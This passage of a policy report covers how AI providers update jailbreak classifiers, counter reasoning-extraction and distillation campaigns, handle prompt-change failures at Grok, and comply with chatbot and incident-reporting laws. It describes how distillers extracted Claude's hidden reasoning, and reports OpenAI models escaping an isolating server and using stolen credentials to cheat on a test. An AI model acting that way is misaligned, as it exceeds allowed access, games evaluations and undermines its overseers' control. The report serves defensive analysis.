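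- patterns that match the text of known attacks
- an input classifier retrained on the imitations
- a simpler classifier that works on embeddings of the prompts
- an input classifier that receives the five most similar past attacks along with each new prompt
- protective text that the service adds to the user's prompt

The retrained classifier did best, cutting the success rate of the same attacks more than 240-fold and that of altered versions it had not been trained on more than 15-fold. Text patterns worked nearly as well at first but much worse once the attackers varied their method. The retrained classifier only slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts, though the researchers admit that this result looks somewhat better than it should because they drew the harmless training prompts and the test prompts from the same collection, WildChat. They also assumed that the provider could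 recognise a successful jailbreak after sending the answer, which usually requires a stored copy.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a production system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026. Staff first confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write some 4,000 training examples in five hours. The system spends three more hours checking these and discarding many that the current classifier already handles easily. Retraining then takes six hours. The whole process takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the new version needs extra training. It used to take Sangfor's staff 40 to 90 hours.

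Half of the generated examples are harmless, and they are important because they teach the classifier to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones on the same subject. When Sangfor added a category for requests that help people gamble, every harmless example was also about gambling, such as material that discourages it, so a classifier that flagged every mention of gambling would have failed. Sangfor's original classifier caught 43% of the harmful gambling requests and wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones. After retraining, it caught 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones.

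Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a less widely used language, because the models that generate the examples are weak in such languages. One of the categories it learned was misinformation about territorial sovereignty, a sensitive subject for the Chinese government, so the method can speed up political censorship as easily as protection against fraud.

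The 16 hours begin when staff start examining the evidence, so they exclude any weeks that the abuse went unnoticed. The study also doesn't establish whether retraining was necessary. YuFeng-XGuard, one of the rival classifiers, can accept new rules without retraining. Its larger version scored an F1 of only 11% on territorial sovereignty, but Ming and colleagues ran every rival with its standard prompt, so it apparently never received the new rule. A written policy might have closed some of the gap in minutes, and a provider could use one to hold off an attack while gathering examples for a faster, more accurate classifier.

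Retraining on a new threat can make a classifier worse at recognising old ones. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes leaving the existing classifiers unchanged, training a separate one for each new threat, and updating only the program that decides which classifier gets each request. Sangfor instead retrains from the same starting model each time, on the examples it has kept from every earlier round.

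A third approach avoids retraining. The system in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) looks up known attacks in a set of databases, which it refreshes on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly. It also searches for new research papers on jailbreaks and stores a summary of each technique, so it can have a record of an attack before anyone tries it on the service. With a monthly schedule, though, attackers could have up to four weeks to use a new attack before the databases are updated.

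### What Anthropic changed after the distillation campaigns

Anthropic responded to the distillation campaigns by changing its account rules, classifiers and API. In February 2026 it found that fraudsters most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, so it tightened verification for those accounts. It also built classifiers to recognise prompts meant to draw out Claude's reasoning.

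The reasoning is especially valuable because a rival can train a model to imitate the steps as well as the answers. Claude therefore returned a "thinking signature" instead of its raw reasoning. Anthropic's API could use this reference to look up the reasoning when the conversation continued. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the signature, opening a new conversation and getting Claude to turn it back into text. Another company, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

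Anthropic's remedy, which it calls preserved thinking, ties each block of reasoning to the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message. When a developer's software sends a block back, the service checks whether any of these have changed. If they have, as they would in a new conversation, the check fails, and on Claude Fable 5.2 Anthropic returns an error instead of an answer.

Honest developers also edit earlier context. OpenRouter's example is a reminder that applies to one turn, such as a note that the user can't see a tool's output. Developers used to insert the note into the conversation and delete it from the next request, and the check treats that deletion as tampering. Anthropic now lets developers send a temporary instruction instead, but they have to rewrite their software to use it.

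Anthropic began with new accounts to limit the disruption. According to LiteLLM, which makes software that connects programs to many models, the check on Fable 5.1 applies to accounts created from 31 August 2026. It applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. Starting with new accounts was sensible because it gave established businesses more time while still reaching resellers, who constantly replace the accounts they lose. But a reseller with a stock of older accounts could have kept editing earlier context on Fable 5.1.

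Anthropic also makes Claude summarise its reasoning, so that stolen transcripts are less useful for training. But this gives honest developers less detail when they try to find out why an agent made a mistake.

In April 2026, TechRadar reported that Anthropic had separately introduced identity checks for what the company called "a few use cases". Anthropic can now require a check when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't pass. Users have to photograph a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, student cards or digital driving licences.

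These identity checks should hurt resellers far more than ordinary users. Resellers running a network of 20,000 accounts might need documents from thousands of people, although they could pay or trick those people into helping. An honest user may fail because of a blurry photo, so Anthropic allows several attempts. Someone whose only identification is digital has a harder problem. Persona, an outside verification company, holds the documents and selfies, which gives thieves another possible target.

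It is too early to tell how well this works, because the totals in Anthropic's September report stop in July, a month before preserved thinking began. The check also would not stop a company that trains on Claude's ordinary answers or, like SenseTime, buys transcripts from others.

### Testing, staged release and rollback

A regression test reruns cases that a system already handled correctly, to check whether a change has broken any of them. Sangfor releases a new version only if its F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. If F1 on the new threat is below 90%, the system generates new examples and tries again. Any other version gets extra training.

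Because Sangfor's rule compares each version only with the one before, a classifier could lose four points on an old threat in each of six rounds, 24 in all, and pass every time. This hasn't happened at Sangfor, where the F1 for attacks in classical Chinese was 96.7% when the classifier first learned them and 96.2% five rounds later. Comparing each version's score with the best earlier one would remove the risk.

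Regression tests are usually too small to reveal a modest rise in false alarms. Suppose a new classifier raises the false positive rate from 0.10% to 0.15%. On a service with 100 million exchanges a day, it would wrongly flag 50,000 more of them. In a test of 10,000 harmless prompts, the old classifier would flag about 10 and the new one about 15, and chance could easily produce that difference. If both scored a million live exchanges, the counts would be about 1,000 and 1,500, a difference chance would almost never produce.

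A trial run without enforcement, like the month that Anthropic's probe-based system spent in shadow mode, makes this comparison possible. Harm is so rare that nearly all the extra flags will be false, though reviewers need to read a sample to be sure. A provider has time for such a trial when the old safeguards still work. When attackers are already exploiting a gap, a trial leaves it open longer, so the provider may have to enforce the new rules immediately, accept more false alarms and correct them later.

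In a staged release, the provider applies the change to a small share of users first and widens it if nothing goes wrong. Preserved thinking was released this way, with the first users chosen by account age. During the rollout, an attacker with many accounts can send the same prompts from accounts under the old and new rules, and any difference in the answers reveals what the provider changed.

Rollback means returning to the previous version. Sangfor trains each version from the same starting model, so it can discard a bad one without affecting the next. But rollback reopens the gap that the change was meant to close. If the old version isn't safe either, the provider can send risky requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable, or switch the feature off.

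### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok answers users' posts on the social network X, which belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Changes to Grok's instructions went badly wrong three times in 2025. In February, Grok refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation.

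On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed Grok's prompt again, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects such as business software. xAI said the change was unauthorised and whoever made it had got around its review process, according to VentureBeat. It didn't name the person or explain how they had avoided review. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that no employee could alter them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

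None of this prevented the third failure, in July. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the Independence Day weekend xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated another part of the software, and the update added old instructions to the prompt by mistake. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and once called itself "MechaHitler".

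xAI's engineers tested the instructions to find out which ones were responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The other two told it to match the tone of the post and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. A reviewer might have passed both without comment, since a friendly chatbot should do roughly that. In a thread full of hateful posts, however, matching the tone meant joining in. A test that included such threads would have had a good chance of catching the problem.

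The update stayed live for 16 hours, until about three in the afternoon, although xAI had noticed bad replies that morning. It would have been safer to switch Grok off or undo the update first and look for the cause afterwards. The monitoring team that xAI had promised in May either missed the replies overnight or couldn't stop them.

Publishing the prompts didn't help either. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published versions. xAI updated the published prompts by hand, and he recommended updating them automatically with every release. Automatic updates would help only if they included the complete text that reaches the model, because the harmful lines in July came from other code. Reviewers inside a company also need that complete text.

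xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system and published the new prompt. By November 2025 its public collection covered Grok 4, Grok 3, two features on X and the text it adds to API requests, whereas the Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published nothing comparable for their leading models. In its safety framework, xAI (2025) lists system prompts among its safeguards against weapons of mass destruction and other severe harms. A careless edit could therefore weaken one of its protections against much worse things than offensive posts.

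### Honest users and verified access

Stricter rules are hardest on honest people whose work resembles an attack, such as security researchers who write exploits. Providers have responded with verified access, in which users prove who they are and what they do, and the provider relaxes certain rules for them.

After studying 832 accounts it had banned, Anthropic expanded its classifiers and probes to cover the techniques that the riskiest users favoured. Guru and colleagues explain that defenders use some of the same techniques, so Anthropic now routes higher-risk cyber requests through a Cyber Verification Program. xAI may answer otherwise restricted requests from users it has vetted, such as outside safety auditors and large business customers. Anthropic argues that classifiers can guard the most dangerous biological material, but that deciding who should get the rest requires stored logs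 and information about the account and the institution behind it.

Verification gives the provider information that isn't in the prompt, but fraudsters can target the verification programme itself. Security research was one of the routes they exploited most in early 2026. Proof of identity is also weak evidence of good intentions. One data thief in Anthropic's September report would have looked like a respectable researcher on paper. He claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted.

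Honest people can fail verification. A student who looks for flaws in open-source software at home has no employer to vouch for them, and xAI's examples of trusted users don't include anyone like that.

Suppose 10,000 security professionals and 100 criminals apply for access, and the provider admits 9,000 of the professionals and five of the criminals, wrongly refusing 1,000 professionals. That may well be a good tradeoff for help with ordinary exploits, because the professionals can fix far more flaws than five criminals can use, and the provider can watch the admitted accounts closely. But if the provider is offering help with making a virus more transmissible, one wrongly admitted person could do more harm than all the others do good.

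## How are a live system's rules changed when the law changes?

Companies usually get more warning of a new law than of a new attack. California's governor signed Senate Bill 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In those 11 weeks, companies had to decide whether the law covered their products and turn its requirements into notices, timers and classifiers.

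### From legal text to a chat window

The law, reproduced in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, a business's own operations or technical help, so it doesn't cover the insurer's claims assistant. The definition probably covers ChatGPT, because some people use it for company, though many use it only for work. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) warns that the line between a companion and a purely functional chatbot may not always be clear.

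The duties fall on the "operator", meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to a user in California. If a start-up builds a companion app on Claude, the start-up is the operator. The studio behind the dating apps with hidden chatbots would also have been an operator if Californians used its apps, and it would have broken the first duty in the table by instructing its chatbots never to admit to being automated.

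| Duty in SB 243 | What the operator has to build | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled | A notice in the chat window | Whether one notice is enough in a long role-play |
| Maintain and publish a protocol against self-harm content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services | A classifier on users' messages, a notice with hotline details, and limits on the model's answers | How sure the classifier must be |
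| Remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | A timer linked to the user's age record | How long a pause ends a "continuing" interaction |
| Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing known minors sexually explicit images or urging them to have sex | Filters linked to the same record | What is reasonable |
| Report the number of crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year | A counter | Which methods of measuring suicidal thoughts are "evidence-based" |

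The annual reports start on 1 July 2027 and cover the previous calendar year, so operators needed a working counter from the day the law took effect. The reports must not include personal information. A counter doesn't need the text of any conversation, so an operator can comply and still delete its logs on the usual schedule.

The referral counts will be hard to interpret. Suppose two operators each handle 10 million conversations a year, and users express suicidal thoughts in 5,000 of them. The first operator's classifier catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 0.01% of the others, so it reports about 4,000 referrals. The second catches 95% and wrongly flags 0.2%, so it reports about 24,700. The second operator protects more people, but its chatbot will look six times as dangerous when the office publishes the figures. A wrong referral only shows someone a hotline number they didn't need,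 so the second operator has probably chosen the better threshold.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But the duties towards minors apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor, so an operator that avoids finding out has fewer duties.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025, two weeks before the governor signed SB 243. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, had sued the company a month earlier. OpenAI also announced its age prediction system that September, but began to roll it out in January 2026, shortly after the law took effect. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats, and gave questions from regulators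 as one of its reasons. In December, Anthropic described a classifier that shows Claude users a banner with crisis contacts when it detects signs of suicidal thoughts.

These changes match the law's requirements fairly well, but their timing makes it hard to credit the law alone. Lawsuits and press coverage were pushing companies in the same direction, and the bill had been public for months before it passed. SB 243 probably had a clearer effect on small companion apps that nobody was suing, but their makers rarely announce product changes.

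OpenAI has since put its protections for minors into a product called ChatGPT for Teens. It automatically moves users to it if they state an age between 13 and 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. Users can't turn the protections off.

### Adam's Law and a six-month gap

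On 10 September 2026 California replaced SB 243's rules for minors with much more detailed ones in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine (full text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). An operator must now either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026), so not knowing a user's age no longer reduces the operator's duties.

Treating every user as a child would be restrictive. By default, a child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the service can't send notifications or remember earlier conversations, though the memory rules are looser from age 16. Only a parent can change these settings. An operator that applied these limits to everyone could lift them only for users it actually knew to be adults, so most large services will presumably check ages instead.

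Age checks make mistakes too. Suppose a service has a million users, 100,000 of them under 18, and its check recognises 95% of the children but wrongly classes 5% of the adults as children. The children's version would go to 95,000 children and 45,000 adults, and the other 5,000 children would get the adult version. To reduce these errors, the law directs operators first to the age signal that phone operating systems and app stores must supply under another California law. That signal will be wrong if someone entered the wrong age when setting up the device.

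Under the final text of California's Adam's Law, chatbot operators that ban children are exempt from the risk assessments, time limits and parental controls. They must still check ages or apply the child protections to everyone, and publish a description of how they do it. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it does not allow users under 18, but the exemption is only partial, and a ban in Anthropic's terms is not enough to comply.

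The two laws leave a gap in protections for minors in the first half of 2027. Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January and deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, but most of the replacements, including the time limits and the rules on romantic role-play, don't start until 1 July. Until then, neither law will require an operator to remind a known 14-year-old to take a break or to keep sexual images from them. The general self-harm protocol stays in force throughout, and other laws may cover the worst conduct. Few companies would remove working safeguards for half a year, but a family whose child was harmed in that period could not sue under the deleted provisions.

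### Laws that require incident reports

SB 243 and Adam's Law regulate how chatbots interact with their users. Other laws require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Some duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

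- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

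A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. That version is much closer to California's SB 53, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* gives a single definition of a critical safety incident for California, New York and Illinois. But New York gives developers much less time to report an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), written before the final version became law, lists a limit of 72 hours once the developer has a "reasonable belief" that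 an incident has occurred, and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. IAPP's *The new frontier* confirms that New York kept a shorter deadline than California. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can also write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act has required providers of the largest general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2025. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are covered, a tenth of California's threshold. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds providers either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter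 on safety and security, and Meta refused.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest incident that counts | One injury, if someone stole the weights or the developer lost control of the model | As in California | One death, or serious harm to one person's health |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
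| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | In use by the companies that signed it |

The code also requires the company to report progress at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, submit a final report within 60 days after that, and keep records for at least five years.

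### How much monitoring do these laws require?

Most of the abuse that providers report publicly would not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The hackers who used Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025 broke into only a handful, and Anthropic reported no damage near the $1 billion threshold. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, far below the threshold of 50, without the expert help with weapons or autonomous model behaviour that the definition requires. The European definition is broader because it includes incidents that lead to a death indirectly. If a chatbot had helped the attacker in a similar shooting in France, the provider might have to report the shooting within ten days, although the provider could dispute whether the chatbot contributed.

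A more difficult case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the models found an unknown flaw in a server that was supposed to isolate them, reached the internet, and used a chain of weaknesses and stolen credentials to get information that would help them cheat on a test. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. The law's exception for tests designed to provoke deception of the developer might not cover this test, because it was designed to measure hacking ability. But it is debatable whether getting past a technical barrier amounts to deceiving OpenAI.

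OpenAI seems to have concluded that the law should be clearer. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Its proposal would explicitly require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get around other companies' security.

SB 53's deadline has a more general weakness, because the 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police. That tip was far too minor to count under SB 53, but a developer that took as long to find a serious incident would still meet the deadline if it reported within 15 days of finding it. New York's "reasonable belief" standard makes it harder to delay a report by calling an investigation unfinished, but its deadline also depends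 on when the developer learns of the incident. A developer that keeps few records will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

SB 53 indirectly requires large developers to look for critical safety incidents. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they identify these incidents, and they must comply with it. How much monitoring the law requires therefore depends on what each developer promises. The EU code is more specific. It directs companies to look beyond their own logs, for instance at police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and deployers to report problems.

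According to Dunne (2026), an Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026 makes developers hire an independent auditor to examine their safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction does. An auditor could compare a company's monitoring with the promises in its framework, but a good result would reveal little about abuse that nobody had found.

Regulators also have to decide what to do with the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to sort incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. SB 53 also lets the public file reports, but the office is only required to review those from developers and can choose whether to review the public's. Leaving public reports unread would be a mistake, because outsiders have sometimes noticed abuse that a provider missed, as the tip from All Eyes on Wagner showed. From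 2027 the office must produce an annual summary with names removed. The reports themselves are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders may learn only how many incidents there were and roughly what kind.

### One rule everywhere, or a different rule in each place

A company that operates in several places can apply the strictest rule to everyone or vary its behaviour by region. The better choice depends mostly on who the strict rule burdens.

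Reporting deadlines burden only the provider, so it makes sense to use one fast procedure for all of them. If a developer discovers a serious incident at noon on Monday 1 March 2027, New York's report is due by noon on Thursday and California's by 16 March. A team that files every report within 72 hours will meet both deadlines, but it will need a faster procedure for critical infrastructure incidents in Europe, where the limit is two days. Some reports written this quickly will contain errors, but California's SB 53 lets developers amend them later.

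Usage limits burden users. Two hours a day is a plausible limit for a 13-year-old in California, but it would be absurd for an adult in Norway using the chatbot to write a thesis. OpenAI's separate version for teenagers is a compromise, because it applies strict rules to them but not to adults.

Applying the strictest rule everywhere would also spread bad laws. Sangfor's classifier treats some statements about territorial sovereignty as misinformation, as Chinese rules require. If a provider enforced the strictest speech law it faced on all its users, a student in Canada could not discuss Taiwan freely.

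Regional rules are also hard to apply because a provider usually infers a user's location from the network address, which people can disguise with a virtual private network. When a request comes through a deployer's software, the provider normally sees only the deployer's server. A companion app with a server in Texas may have most of its users in California, and only the app's operator can tell. California's decision to place the duties on the operator therefore works better than placing them on the model's provider would.

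Companies have an interest in a single national rule. In 2025 OpenAI argued against separate state laws, and its vice president Chris Lehane signalled support for a federal moratorium on them. By 2026 the company was helping to write state laws. Diario TI reports that OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that can later become the basis for a federal one. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of the state one. However, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of the most advanced models.

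### Dates that move

Companies often have to build for a legal deadline that later changes. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, days before many were due to apply. New York's legislature repealed and replaced the original text of the RAISE Act before any of it took effect, according to the bill published by the New York State Senate. SB 243's rules for minors will have lasted exactly one year.

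Adam's Law contains two versions of its section on independent audits, and which one applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027. The first audits aren't due until 2029, so the uncertainty does little harm. SB 53's definitions could change sooner, because a state agency must recommend updates to them every year, starting by 1 January 2027. In November 2026 California also published recommendations for further AI safety laws, including security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

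It makes sense to store a limit such as "one hour per session" as a setting for each region and age group, so that staff can change it without rebuilding the product. When a law is delayed, companies that prepared early lose more than those that waited, which gives companies a reason to wait next time.

### Duties that conflict

Some duties conflict. Adam's Law requires the operator of a companion chatbot to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years if it warns a parent about an imminent threat of suicide, or learns that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. The operator must not delete the child's account during that time. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat within 30 days, so from July 2027 it will need a way to pause deletion for individual users.

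European law could make this harder. Suppose a 16-year-old from Berlin has such a conversation while staying in San Diego, then goes home and asks the operator to erase it. If the GDPR applies, the operator can't refuse on the basis of a legal obligation under California's law, because that exception covers only obligations under EU law or a member state's law. The operator could probably rely on the exception for data needed in legal claims, but only if a claim is a realistic prospect.

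Another difficulty arises when a parent is the danger. When an operator sees a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it can notify the parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line, but it must not notify the parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm. The later section on children who have already seriously harmed themselves requires the operator to notify a parent "if practicable" and does not repeat the exception. A careful operator would apply the exception in both cases, but the text doesn't clearly allow it.

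### Which changes do companies attribute to the law?

OpenAI and Anthropic date the revisions to their published rules and usually give a reason. The table groups some of the main revisions by reason.

| Date | Revision | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications | Its own judgement: it would monitor for violations instead |
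| January 2024 | OpenAI rewrote its usage policies and dropped an explicit ban on military uses | Its own judgement: clearer rules |
| January 2025 | OpenAI clarified what applicable laws prohibit | Law |
| August 2025 | Anthropic added prohibitions on attacking computers and networks | Threats: agents that could help with malware and cyberattacks |
| August 2025 | Anthropic relaxed its broad ban on political content | Its own judgement, after users complained that the ban blocked legitimate work |
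| September 2025 | Anthropic barred companies majority-owned from countries where it doesn't sell, such as China, wherever they operate | Law and threats together |
| October 2025 | OpenAI merged its rules into one set for all its products | Its own judgement: consistency |
| October 2026 | OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave | Its own judgement: more capable models need to handle cases that instructions don't cover |

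The companies credited the law with few of these changes. One reason is that usage policies already tell customers to obey the law, so a new statute often needs no new wording. Legal changes appear instead in age checks, crisis notices and regional terms. Companies may also prefer to present a change as their own idea, since admitting that a law forced it would suggest that the product had been unsafe. Adam's Law makes the legal influence easier to trace, because it requires operators that admit children to publish a child safety policy explaining how they meet particular requirements.

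A company may also give several reasons for one rule. Anthropic cited legal, regulatory and security risks for its ownership rule of September 2025, which came before the distillation campaigns that the company made public in 2026. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which concern mattered most.

OpenAI's October 2026 revision moved from detailed instructions towards general values, which leaves more to the model's judgement. Laws such as SB 243 need a more mechanical method. SB 243 requires operators to remind every known minor to take a break at least once every three hours. A model that understands why long sessions are bad for teenagers may suggest a break at a good moment, but an operator will still want a timer to make sure the reminders are sent on schedule.
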